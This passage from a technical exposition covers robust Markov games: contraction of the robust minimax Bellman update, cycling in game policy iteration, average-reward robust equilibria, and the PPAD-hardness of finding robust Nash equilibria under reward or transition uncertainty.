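Here nature faces a penalty of $1/\theta$ per unit of KL divergence instead of a fixed limit on the divergence. The minimising distribution is the exponentially tilted one from before, with $\lambda=1/\theta$. The KL backup is the entropic risk of the next-state value minus $\lambda\sigma$, maximised over $\lambda$. In finance, this quantity is called the *entropic value at risk* at level $e^{-\sigma}$. A radius of $\sigma=0.08$ corresponds to a level of about 0.92.

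The TV backup has a similar interpretation in terms of the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\delta$, which is the average over the worst fraction $\delta$ of outcomes. The greedy method moves probability $\sigma$ from the best states to the worst state, so the TV backup equals $(1-\sigma)$ times the CVaR at level $1-\sigma$, plus $\sigma\min V$. The contamination backup has the same form, with the ordinary mean in place of the CVaR.

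The equivalence holds one step at a time, so the robust value of a whole game is computed by applying a risk measure recursively. This generally differs from the risk of the total reward. Suppose a player tosses two fair coins, one per step, and earns 1 for each head. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.5. Applied at each step, CVaR averages the worst half of each toss, which is always tails, and gives 0. In robust terms, nature may double the probability of tails at both tosses, which quadruples the probability of two tails, whereas the CVaR of the total allows that probability only to double.

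A KL ball limits nature's deviation from the nominal transition separately at each step, so the robust value depends on how the uncertainty is spread over time as well as on the distribution of the total reward. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic risk measure, including its limits (the expectation and the worst outcome), avoids this dependence on timing. The entropic risk measure penalizes nature's KL divergence from the nominal transition at the same rate at every step.

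## Does repeating the Bellman update converge when play never ends?

When the number of steps is fixed, backward induction solves the robust equation in one pass. When play never ends, a solver starts from a guess and repeats the update until the values stop changing. In the discounted shared-payoff model, this converges from any starting guess. It may not converge if each player has its own worst case, or if the players care about average reward instead of a discounted total.

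For the shared-payoff model, write one update as an operator $T$ that turns a guess $V$ into a new guess:

$$(TV)(s)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma}(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big].$$

The uncertainty set is fully rectangular and stays the same over time.

### Each update shrinks the error

Take two guesses $V$ and $W$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest gap between them at any state. Let $P_W$ be the row that minimises the expected value of $W$ at some state and pair of actions. Nature could use the same row against $V$, so

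$$\inf_P\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}P_W(s')V(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}P_W(s')W(s')+\epsilon\;=\;\inf_P\sum_{s'}P(s')W(s')+\epsilon .$$

The same argument with $V$ and $W$ exchanged gives the reverse bound, so the two robust backups differ by at most $\epsilon$. After discounting, the entries of the two stage games differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. A matrix game's value moves by no more than its entries do, and therefore

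$$\max_s|TV(s)-TW(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|V(s)-W(s)|.$$

Such an operator is a *γ-contraction*. The proof does not depend on the shape or radius of the uncertainty set, so the factor $\gamma$ is the same for every set in the previous section.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point. Each update moves the guess by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the update before it, so the guesses converge to a limit $V^\star$ with $TV^\star=V^\star$. Two fixed points a distance $\epsilon>0$ apart would have to satisfy $\epsilon\le\gamma\epsilon$, which is impossible because $\gamma<1$.

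Optimal mixtures of the stage games built from $V^\star$ form stationary policies $\mu^\star$ and $\nu^\star$ that are optimal in the whole game. As with a fixed number of steps, $\mu^\star$ guarantees the value of every stage game, so applying the evaluation update for $\mu^\star$ and any stationary $\nu$ to $V^\star$ gives at least $V^\star$, however often we repeat it. The update is also a contraction, so repeating it converges to the pair's robust value, which is therefore at least $V^\star$. Likewise, the max-player can't get more than $V^\star$ against $\nu^\star$ with any policy. Remembering past play doesn't help the min-player against $\mu^\star$, because once $\mu^\star$ is fixed, the min-player and nature together face a one-player problem with a stationary solution.

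### How many updates are enough?

After $k$ updates the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a first guess of zero, the initial error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an accuracy of $\epsilon$ needs at most

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

updates. This bounds the error in the values, but a user also wants to know how good the resulting policies are. Badger and colleagues bound this using the *Bellman residual*, the largest change that one more update would make at any state. If the residual of $V$ is $\psi$, the optimal mixtures of the stage games built from $V$ form an approximate saddle point, in which neither player can gain more than $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\psi$ by switching policy. They state the result for ordinary Markov games, but the proof uses only contractions, so it also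 covers the robust update. The solver can compute $\psi$ without knowing $V^\star$, which makes it a convenient stopping rule.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Updates for values within 0.01 | Updates for policies within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 985 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 12,199 |

The number of updates grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for discounted decision processes scale with this quantity too.

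Errors in solving the stage games also add up. If each update is off by at most $\delta$, the values can stay wrong by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ however long the solver runs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 0.0001 in the stage games allows an error of up to 0.01 in the values.

Many games converge faster than the bound. Consider again Renault's game with one undecided state, where a discount factor of 0.9 gave a value of about 7.60. Suppose that nature can move 0.1 of the probability after every pair of actions in that state, while wins and losses remain permanent. Nature always moves it towards a loss. If $V$ is the value of the undecided state, the stage game has rows $(0.81V,\,9.1)$ and $(9.1,\,0)$, and the update is

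$$V\;\leftarrow\;\frac{82.81}{18.2-0.81V}.$$

Repeating the update from 0 gives 4.55, 5.71, 6.10, 6.25, 6.30 and 6.32, and the limit is about 6.34. The general bound allows an error of up to 3.4 after six updates, but the actual error is 0.014. The old estimate of $V$ matters only if both players choose action 1. Near the solution, this happens a little under half the time, so each update multiplies the error by about 0.39.

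### Why policy iteration can cycle

Value iteration, the method above, changes the values only a little at each update when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Policy iteration takes larger steps. It finds the best policy for the current values, computes that policy's value exactly by solving a system of linear equations, and repeats. With one decision-maker, each new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's from every state. The method never returns to a policy it has replaced, so it stops at an optimal one.

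Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the natural extension of policy iteration to games in 1969. Each iteration solves the stage game at every state, fixes both players' mixed strategies, and computes the value of that pair. Because both policies change at once, the value can go up or down between iterations, and the method may never converge. In 1978, Van der Wal published a game in which it does not converge.

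A game with one live state shows how this happens. The discount factor is 0.9 and the kernel is known exactly. The min-player either pays 1 and play continues, or passes. If the min-player passes, the max-player's choice determines whether the game stops for good or the max-player pays 1 and play continues.

| | Min-player pays | Min-player passes |
|---|---|---|
| Max-player stops | $1+0.9V$ | 0 |
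| Max-player pays | $1+0.9V$ | $-1+0.9V$ |

The value is 0, because the min-player passes and the max-player stops. Policy iteration started at $V=10$ never reaches it. At $V=10$, continuing looks so valuable that the max-player pays 1 to continue, and the min-player passes because that concedes 8 instead of 10. If both play like this forever, the max-player pays 1 at every step, so the evaluation returns $-10$. At $V=-10$, continuing looks so bad for the max-player that the min-player pays 1 to keep the game going. If the min-player does this forever, the evaluation returns 10, so the method alternates between 10 and $-10$. Value iteration from the same start gives 8, 6.2, 4.58, 3.12, 1.81 and 0.63, and reaches 0 at the seventh update.

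The Hoffman–Karp algorithm is a safe alternative that evaluates the max-player's policy against the min-player's best reply instead of a fixed reply. Each evaluation requires solving a whole decision problem, so the method can be slower than value iteration.

Filar and Tolwinski tried to remove the cycles from Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method while keeping its fast evaluation. The method is equivalent to Newton's method for driving the sum of squared Bellman residuals to zero. Filar and Tolwinski shortened each Newton step until it reduced that sum by a set amount, and in 1991 they published a proof of convergence. Badger and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The sum of squares has kinks where a stage game switches from one solution to another, and at a kink the Newton step may fail to reduce the sum however much it is shortened.

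Their counterexample has three states and a discount factor of 0.6. Only the min-player has a choice, and only in state 1, where both actions give the max-player a reward of $-\sqrt2/2$. One action leads to state 2, where the reward is $-1/2$ forever, and the other to state 3, where it is $1/2$ forever. If all values start at zero, the two actions look equally good, and the algorithm may pick the one leading to state 3. Any step in the resulting direction, however short, makes state 2 look better for the min-player and increases the sum of squares, so the search for a step length never ends. Ordinary policy iteration solves this example in two rounds, so the safeguard causes the failure. In a second example, with a discount factor of 0.8, the algorithm fails from the starting values that Filar and Tolwinski prescribed.

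### Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration

Badger and colleagues offer a replacement, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which checks the residual after each policy evaluation. One round works as follows.

1. Solve the stage games for the current values $V$, and evaluate the resulting pair of policies exactly to get a candidate $u$.
2. If the residual of $u$ is so large that $m$ ordinary updates might not bring it down to $\gamma$ times the residual of $V$, discard $u$ and apply one ordinary update to $V$.
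3. Otherwise, apply ordinary updates to $u$ until its residual is that small, and adopt the result.

The user chooses $m$. Every round multiplies the residual by at most $\gamma$, so RCPI cannot cycle and, in the worst case, needs no more rounds than value iteration. In the paying game with $m=0$, RCPI rejects the candidate $-10$ because it has the same residual as $10$, and then proceeds like value iteration.

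The tests used random Markov games with up to ten actions per player, and three kinds of robust decision problem with an $L_1$ budget at each state. The three were an inventory problem, a grid world with random wind, and gambler's ruin, in which a player bets until reaching a target or going broke. The large problems used discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The table gives median running times in seconds, with no limit on $m$.

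| Large problems | Value iteration | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | Filar–Tolwinski | RCPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov games, 200–1,000 states | 253.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Inventory, 40–200 states | 23,629.6 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| Gambler's ruin, 200–1,000 states | 106.6 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Grid world, 16–400 states | 145.2 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

RCPI was over 100 times faster than value iteration on the Markov games and the inventory problems, but only 2 and 6 times faster on the other two. In gambler's ruin, the only reward comes at the target, and each update carries its effect back by just one bet, so the exact evaluations between updates are mostly wasted. RCPI was about as fast as the two methods without a convergence guarantee. The medians don't show that one of these, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method, got stuck in a cycle on the large inventory problems.

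Badger and colleagues tested games and robust decision problems separately, but did not test games with uncertain transition kernels. RCPI's guarantee depends only on the update being a contraction, so it extends to the robust minimax update if the evaluation step holds the worst-case transition rows fixed along with the players' mixed strategies.

### What survives when each player has its own worst case

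In the separate-sets model, the contraction argument still applies to every calculation that involves one player's score at a time. For a fixed pair of policies, the updates for $V^+$ and $V^-$ are both γ-contractions. The updates for the two security values are also γ-contractions.

Computing a best response is a contraction too. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, fix the other players' policies and average the rewards and uncertainty sets over their actions, which leaves a robust decision problem for one player. If the min-player uses $\nu$, the max-player's update is

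$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma^+}(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Checking a proposed equilibrium is therefore easy. Compute each player's best response to the other, and see whether either player gains by switching.

Finding an equilibrium by iteration is harder. The natural method solves a two-matrix stage game at each state, picks a Nash equilibrium, and uses the players' scores there as the new values. But a stage game can have several equilibria with different scores, and a tiny change in the payoffs can change which one the method picks. In the game below, each cell lists the total reward in the max-player's worst case, followed by the total in the min-player's worst case.

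| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| $a_2$ | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The outcome is certain if the actions match and uncertain otherwise, so both players prefer to match, and both $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ are equilibria. Suppose the method picks the equilibrium where the two players' worst-case values are closest together. Lowering the max-player's entry at $(a_1,b_1)$ to 0.499 makes it pick $(a_2,b_2)$, and lowering the entry at $(a_2,b_2)$ to 0.599 instead makes it pick $(a_1,b_1)$. The two versions of the game differ by 0.001, but the max-player's new value differs by about 0.1, so the update is not a contraction. A rule that picks $(a_1,b_1)$ whenever it is an equilibrium would avoid this jump but have another at the point where $(a_1,b_1)$ stops being one.

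### Average reward: the equation without a discount

Some systems run indefinitely and have no natural discount factor. Roch and Wang mention warehouse robots and communication networks. The players then care about the long-run average reward per step, called the *gain* and written $g$. In the shared-payoff model the equation becomes

$$V(s)+g=\max_p\min_q\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^\sigma(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big].$$

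Here $V$ is the *bias*, which measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. The equation still holds if we add a constant to $V$, so it can determine $V$ only up to a constant.

Without $\gamma$, the argument at the start of the section proves only that errors do not grow. Suppose a game always alternates between two states with rewards 1 and 0, so the average reward is 0.5 per step. Repeating the update from zero gives (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The increases alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two values never rise by the same amount in one update.

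Recall that a contamination set multiplies the discount factor by $1-R$, which restores the contraction even when there is no other discount. Let $W$ be the value of the nominal game with discount factor $1-R$. Substituting $V=W-\min_s W(s)$ solves the average-reward equation, and the gain is

$$g=R\,\min_s W(s).$$

In the swapping example with $R=0.1$, the discounted values are 5.26 and 4.74, so the gain is $0.1 \times 4.74 = 0.474$. A direct calculation gives the same gain. At each step in the state paying 0, nature keeps the game there with probability 0.1, so the game spends $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.474$ of its time in the other state.

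### Which states can the game reach?

For other uncertainty sets, the answer depends on which states the game can reach. The Big Match, a classic game, has no stationary equilibrium even with a known kernel. At each step, the max-player either continues or stops, and the min-player picks left or right. Continuing gives a reward of 0 against left and 1 against right. Stopping fixes the reward forever, at 1 against left and 0 against right. If the max-player's stationary policy never stops, the min-player always picks left and the average reward is 0. If it stops with any positive probability, the min-player always picks right, and the game eventually stops with a reward of 0 forever. The max-player can therefore guarantee an average of only 0 with a stationary policy, while the lowest average the min-player can enforce with a stationary policy is 0.5.

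Roch and Wang also give an example without a stationary equilibrium, but it does not fit the rectangular sets they use elsewhere. It has two kernels that link different pairs of actions at one state, and both players share one worst case. This link causes the gap between max-min and min-max, as in the earlier game with the alarms.

Roch and Wang prove their main results for the separate-sets model, with any number of players, under two alternative conditions. The stronger condition, *irreducibility*, requires that the game can get from any state to any other under every joint policy and every kernel in the uncertainty set. Under this condition, the robust equation for a fixed policy has a solution whose gain is the worst-case average reward and whose bias is unique up to a constant. They report that an earlier proof of solvability for a single decision-maker was wrong.

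To see why irreducibility is enough, take a kernel that gives the policy its lowest average reward, and let $V$ be the bias under that kernel. If some state had an allowed row with a lower expected $V$, nature could switch to it. The game keeps returning to that state, so the switch would lower the average further, which contradicts the choice of kernel. The kernel's rows therefore attain every infimum in the equation.

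From this result, Roch and Wang show that each player's set of best responses is convex, and that limits of best responses are still best responses as the other players' policies vary. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a stationary equilibrium.

The weaker condition requires the game to be *weakly communicating*. For each player, whatever the others do and whichever kernel applies, the states must split into two groups. The game eventually leaves the first group for good under every policy, and within the second group the player can reach any state from any other under some policy. Roch and Wang also assume that the bias solving the optimal equation is unique up to a constant. Under these assumptions, the equation for a fixed policy may have no solution, so they work with the policies that are greedy in the optimal equation. These policies are all best responses, which is enough to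 prove that a stationary equilibrium exists.

### Computing an average-reward equilibrium

Roch and Wang's *robust Nash-Iteration* repeatedly computes the robust backups for every player, picks a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at each state, and uses each player's expected payoff at that equilibrium as the new bias estimate. It stops when, for each player, an update changes the values at all states by the same amount. A policy that meets this condition is an equilibrium.

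Their convergence theorem assumes irreducibility and restricts which stage equilibria the method may pick. Each one must either give every player its highest possible score or be a saddle point. At a saddle point, the proof requires that no player is worse off when the others deviate. When opposed players have separate worst cases, there is often neither kind of equilibrium. At both equilibria of the matching game above, for example, each player is worse off if the other deviates.

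The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that irreducibility makes each update shrink the *span*, the difference between a function's largest and smallest values. The game that swaps between two states is irreducible, but the span of the changes stays at 1, so robust Nash-Iteration never stops. The theorem needs a further condition that rules out such regular cycles. Averaging each new estimate with the old one fixes the problem in this example. The second averaged update raises both values by 0.25, and doubling that gives the correct gain of 0.5.

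A second algorithm, robust TD Descent, adjusts the policies by gradient steps instead of solving stage games. The steps reduce a measure of the policies' distance from equilibrium that is zero only at an equilibrium. Roch and Wang prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of a smoothed version of this measure, but that point may not be an equilibrium.

A solver can also approximate the average-reward game with a discounted one. Under irreducibility, Roch and Wang prove that if discounted equilibria approach a limit as $\gamma$ tends to 1, the limit is an average-reward equilibrium. For any desired accuracy, there is a discount factor close enough to 1 that approximate equilibria of the discounted game are also approximate average-reward equilibria. The contraction results then apply to every step except the choice of stage equilibria, but convergence is slow when the discount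 factor is near 1.

The Big Match shows why reachability matters here too. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the max-player's optimal stationary policy stops with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ at each step, about 1% at $\gamma=0.99$, and guarantees half of the largest possible discounted total. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, this probability tends to zero, and the limiting policy, which never stops, guarantees an average reward of only 0.

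## How hard is it to find an equilibrium when each player has its own uncertainty set?

In the separate-sets model, each stage game has two payoff matrices, $Q^+$ for the max-player and $-Q^-$ for the min-player. An equilibrium always exists, but finding one can be as hard as solving an arbitrary two-player general-sum game. The difficulty comes from how the effect of the uncertainty varies across action pairs, so it does not arise for some common uncertainty sets.

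### What counts as an equilibrium

Write $V_h^{+,\mu,\nu}$ and $V_h^{-,\mu,\nu}$ for the two players' robust values under the policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. The pair is a *robust Nash equilibrium* if neither player can improve its own worst case by switching alone. For every state $s$ and all alternative policies $\mu'$ and $\nu'$,

$$V_1^{+,\mu,\nu}(s)\ge V_1^{+,\mu',\nu}(s),\qquad V_1^{-,\mu,\nu}(s)\le V_1^{-,\mu,\nu'}(s).$$

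Each value is computed under its own worst-case transition kernel, so that kernel may change when a player switches policies. The equilibrium is *Markov perfect* if, at every step, neither player can gain by switching. *Roping in Uncertainty* measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by the most that each player could gain by switching.

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently. Two weaker notions let a mediator draw a pair of actions from a joint distribution $\pi$ and tell each player only its own action. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty*, define a *robust correlated equilibrium*, in which no player gains by replacing the recommended action with another. A *robust coarse correlated equilibrium* only requires that no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation.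 With fully rectangular sets, the condition at one state is

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\,Q^+(a,b)\ge\sum_{b}\pi_B(b)\,Q^+(a',b),\qquad \sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\,Q^-(a,b)\le\sum_{a}\pi_A(a)\,Q^-(a,b')$$

for all actions $a'$ and $b'$, where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the distributions of each player's own action. These inequalities are linear in $\pi$, so a linear program finds a solution. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust correlated equilibrium, and every robust correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

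Correlating their actions can help both players. In the matching game from the previous section, both players prefer $(a_1,b_1)$ or $(a_2,b_2)$ because the outcome is then certain. If a shared coin picks between these two pairs, the max-player expects to gain 0.55 and the min-player expects to lose 0.55. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, the max-player's worst case is a gain of 0.42 and the min-player's is a loss of about 0.63. But both players must trust the shared coin, which an attacker and a defender may not do.

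The uncertainty set can also change which equilibria exist. Ma and colleagues study a coordination game in which one parameter $p$ governs the transitions. If the set contains only values of $p$ below 10/29, both players choose action 0 in the only equilibrium. If it contains only values between 10/29 and 1/2, there are two Nash equilibria, in which the players choose different actions, and every mixture of the two is a robust correlated equilibrium. If the set covers both ranges, only the equilibrium with action 0 remains.

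### Why an equilibrium exists

For a fixed number of steps and fully rectangular sets, the proof that an equilibrium exists uses backward induction, with von Neumann's theorem replaced by Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The induction starts at the last step by choosing an equilibrium of the two-matrix game at each state. The players' equilibrium scores are the next-state values in the robust backups that compute $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ one step earlier, and the process repeats. The resulting strategies form an equilibrium because, against a fixed opponent, each player faces a single-player robust decision problem, and its mixed strategy is optimal at every step of that problem. *Roping in Uncertainty* credits the existence result for this case to Jose Blanchet and colleagues (2023).

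An endless discounted game has no last step to work backward from, so Kardeş and colleagues first fix the other players' stationary policies and show that a player's best-response update is a contraction. The player's best-response values therefore exist and are unique. They then consider the map that takes a set of policies, one per player, to all the best responses to it. An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of this map, meaning that each player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies.

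Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if every set of best responses is non-empty and convex, and if limits of best responses are still best responses. A player's worst-case reward is the minimum of functions that are linear in its own mixture, so it is concave, and any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Limits of best responses are still best responses because the worst-case reward is continuous, since a small change in the policies changes the payoff by a small amount for all data in the uncertainty sets at once. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and closed, bounded uncertainty sets.

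*Roping in Uncertainty* uses the same theorem at each stage of a game with a fixed number of steps. Its proof covers s-rectangular sets, under which the shared-payoff game with the silent alarms had no stable pair of mixtures. In that game, the min-player and nature both lowered the same payoff, so it was concave in the min-player's mixture when it needed to be convex. When each player has a separate worst case, nature raises the min-player's expected loss, which makes it convex in that player's mixture.

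### Methods that search for one

The fixed-point proof gives no way to compute an equilibrium. When the transition sets have flat sides, as interval and total variation (TV) sets do, Kardeş and colleagues write the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations and inequalities containing products of the unknown policies, values and worst-case probabilities. Their game between the internet provider and the router, which has 30 states and two actions per player, took a general-purpose solver at most four minutes. These systems are non-convex, so a solver can fail on larger ones.

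Zhang and colleagues proposed a learning method that does not need to know the transition probabilities. It treats them as fixed and only the rewards as uncertain.

1. The players act, and the environment moves to a next state.
2. The algorithm forms the stage game at that state from every player's current Q-table, with nature choosing the worst allowed rewards separately for each player.
3. It solves for an equilibrium of that game.
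4. It moves each player's Q-value for the last state and actions part of the way towards the worst-case reward plus the discounted value of the equilibrium.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because its update is a contraction, but the update in step 4 may not be one. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove convergence only under certain conditions, mostly adapted from Hu and Wellman's 2003 Nash-Q learning for general-sum games. Nash-Q requires the players to try every action pair in every state infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Like Roch and Wang's robust Nash-Iteration, it also requires every stage game it encounters to have either a saddle point or an equilibrium that gives every player its highest possible score. Stage games between opposed players with separate worst cases often have neither.

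Even when the conditions hold, the method must compute an equilibrium of a general-sum game at every update. Checking every combination of *supports*, the sets of actions that the players use with positive probability, means solving about a million small linear problems when each player has ten actions and about $10^{18}$ when each has thirty.

### PPAD-hardness

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. This works best for yes-or-no questions, but the answer to whether a Nash equilibrium exists is always yes. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a certain argument about graphs.

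The problem involves a huge, finite network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into and one arrow out of each point. One known point has an arrow out and none in. Following the arrows from there never leads back to an earlier point, because the starting point has no arrow in and each later point has only the one already followed. Since the network is finite, the path must end. The task is to find that end, or any other point with exactly one arrow. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but each extra digit in the points' binary names doubles the number of points, so following the path can take exponentially long.

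PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into this one. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a power of the input size. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game with two payoff matrices is in PPAD and is PPAD-hard. Ma and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems.

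### Hiding a general-sum game in the rewards

*Roping in Uncertainty* proves that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for a zero-sum game with one state, one step and uncertain rewards. The proof takes any general-sum game, with payoff matrices $A$ for the row player and $B$ for the column player, and builds a robust zero-sum game with the same equilibria. Subtracting a constant from every payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged, so we can assume that no entry is positive. Define

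$$r^0=\frac{A-B}{2},\qquad w=-\frac{A+B}{2}\ge 0,$$

and let the reward for each pair of actions lie anywhere between $r^0-w$ and $r^0+w$. The max-player's worst reward is $r^0-w=A$. The min-player's worst case is the highest reward, $r^0+w=-B$, and since the min-player pays this amount, its payoff is $B$. Each player therefore judges its options exactly as it would in the game $(A,B)$.

For example, suppose two players want to match but disagree about which match is better:

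$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\-3&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-3\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The robust version has nominal rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for the two matches and 0 for the mismatches. The reward can deviate by up to 1.5 after a match and up to 3 after a mismatch. Each player's worst-case payoff is therefore lower after a mismatch than after either match, which turns the zero-sum game into a coordination game.

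The reward sets in this proof are intervals centred on the nominal reward, and their widths differ between pairs of actions. If every interval had the same width, the uncertainty would subtract the same constant from all of a player's payoffs, and finding an equilibrium would be as easy as in an ordinary zero-sum game.

### The version with uncertain transitions

*Roping in Uncertainty* states the same hardness result for games with two states, two steps and known rewards. In its printed proof, the transition set is a TV ball of radius 1, which contains every distribution over next states. The proof is meant to use the reward $A+w$ in the first step and $-w$ or $+w$ in the second, depending on the state that nature chooses. The construction needs the second reward to depend on the actions in the first step, but as printed it depends on those in the second.

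Changing the rewards cannot repair a hardness construction whose uncertainty sets let nature always choose the next state. In each player's worst case, nature moves the game to the state that is worst for that player, whatever actions the players take. The uncertainty then adds the same constant to all of a player's payoffs at a given step, so a linear program solves each stage game.

The theorem is still true, and a proof can use ordinary TV balls with one common radius $\sigma\le2/3$. Shift and rescale the general-sum game so that all its payoffs lie between 0 and $\sigma/4$. Let the first-step reward be $A(a,b)$. The next state is either good, with a final reward of 1, or bad, with a final reward of 0, and the nominal probability of the good state is

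$$P^0(\text{good}\mid a,b)=\frac{\sigma}{2}-A(a,b)-B(a,b).$$

This probability is between 0 and $\sigma/2$, so the max-player's nature can always reduce it to zero, and $Q^+=A$. The min-player's nature raises it by $\sigma$, which gives

$$Q^-=A+\frac{\sigma}{2}-A-B+\sigma=\frac{3\sigma}{2}-B .$$

The min-player minimizes $Q^-$, which is the same as maximizing $B$, so the robust game has the same equilibria as $(A,B)$. The table shows the matching example after adding 3 to every payoff and multiplying by 0.02, with $\sigma=0.2$.

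| Actions | Reward now | Nominal chance of the good state | Lowest chance | Highest chance | $Q^+$ | $Q^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1,b_1$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| $a_1,b_2$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $a_2,b_1$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $a_2,b_2$ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The max-player ignores the chance of the good state because that chance is always zero in its worst case, while the min-player still cares about the differences between 0.24 and 0.30. The hardness therefore arises because a probability cannot fall below zero, which makes the same radius hurt a player more after some actions than others. It does not depend on oddly shaped sets.

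PPAD-hardness concerns how worst-case computation grows with the number of actions. With two actions per player, solving each stage game by hand takes a few lines. The hardness also doesn't apply to the security values, which still need only one linear program per state and step.

### Robustness as a penalty

*Roping in Uncertainty* also translates robust games into *regularised* games, in which each player receives the nominal payoff minus a penalty that depends on the players' mixtures. Suppose that only the rewards are uncertain, and write the max-player's reward as $r^0+x$, where the table of errors $x$ belongs to a set $\mathcal R$. Under the mixtures $p$ and $q$, the worst case is

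$$\inf_{x\in\mathcal R}\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\big[r^0(a,b)+x(a,b)\big]=\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\,r^0(a,b)-\Omega(p,q),$$

$$\Omega(p,q)=\sup_{x\in\mathcal R}\Big\{-\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\,x(a,b)\Big\}.$$

The robust and regularised games give the same payoffs for every pair of mixed strategies, so they have the same equilibria. Backward induction extends this result to Markov games. When transitions are uncertain, the regularisation penalty also depends on the next-state values.

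Some penalties that researchers add for other reasons also provide robustness. Entropy regularisation, for example, rewards players for randomising and makes many learning algorithms more stable. It corresponds to reward sets in which an action's worst-case reward falls as the player uses it more often. Because these sets depend on the player's own policy, they are a less natural way to describe uncertainty about the environment than a ball around the nominal model.

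The translation doesn't by itself make the problem easier. In the hardness proof, the penalty is $\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)w(a,b)$, which multiplies the two players' mixtures together and can therefore encode a general-sum game. The problem becomes easier if the penalty splits into one part for each player:

$$\Omega(p,q)=\Omega_{\text{own}}(p)+\Omega_{\text{opp}}(q).$$

*Roping in Uncertainty* calls such games *player-decomposable*. The max-player cannot influence the part that depends on $q$, so this part has no effect on its choice, and the same holds for the min-player with the roles exchanged. If $\Omega^+$ and $\Omega^-$ are the players' penalties on their own mixtures, both players behave as if they were playing the zero-sum game with payoff

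$$\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\,r^0(a,b)-\Omega^+(p)+\Omega^-(q).$$

This payoff is concave in $p$ and convex in $q$, so it has a saddle point. Under technical conditions on the penalties, an algorithm can find that saddle point in polynomial time.

Suppose, for example, that for each of the min-player's actions, the vector of reward errors across the max-player's actions has Euclidean length at most $\alpha$. The worst-case errors then lower the max-player's expected reward by $\alpha\sqrt{\sum_a p(a)^2}$, whatever the min-player does. This reduction is $\alpha$ if the max-player always uses one action and $\alpha/\sqrt n$ if it mixes evenly over $n$ actions. The paper describes sets of this type with the operator norm $\infty\to p$, but by its duality lemma, the norm for which the reduction doesn't depend on the min-player's mixture is $1\to p$, which limits each column of errors separately.

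This uncertainty set links the rewards of different actions, so it is s-rectangular but not fully rectangular. Full rectangularity is usually the easiest case for a single decision-maker. With two opposed players, however, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard when the sets are fully rectangular and solvable in polynomial time when they are linked.

### When linear programming is enough

A similar test works for uncertain transitions with fully rectangular sets. Suppose that, at some state,

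$$Q^-(a,b)-Q^+(a,b)=f(a)+g(b).$$

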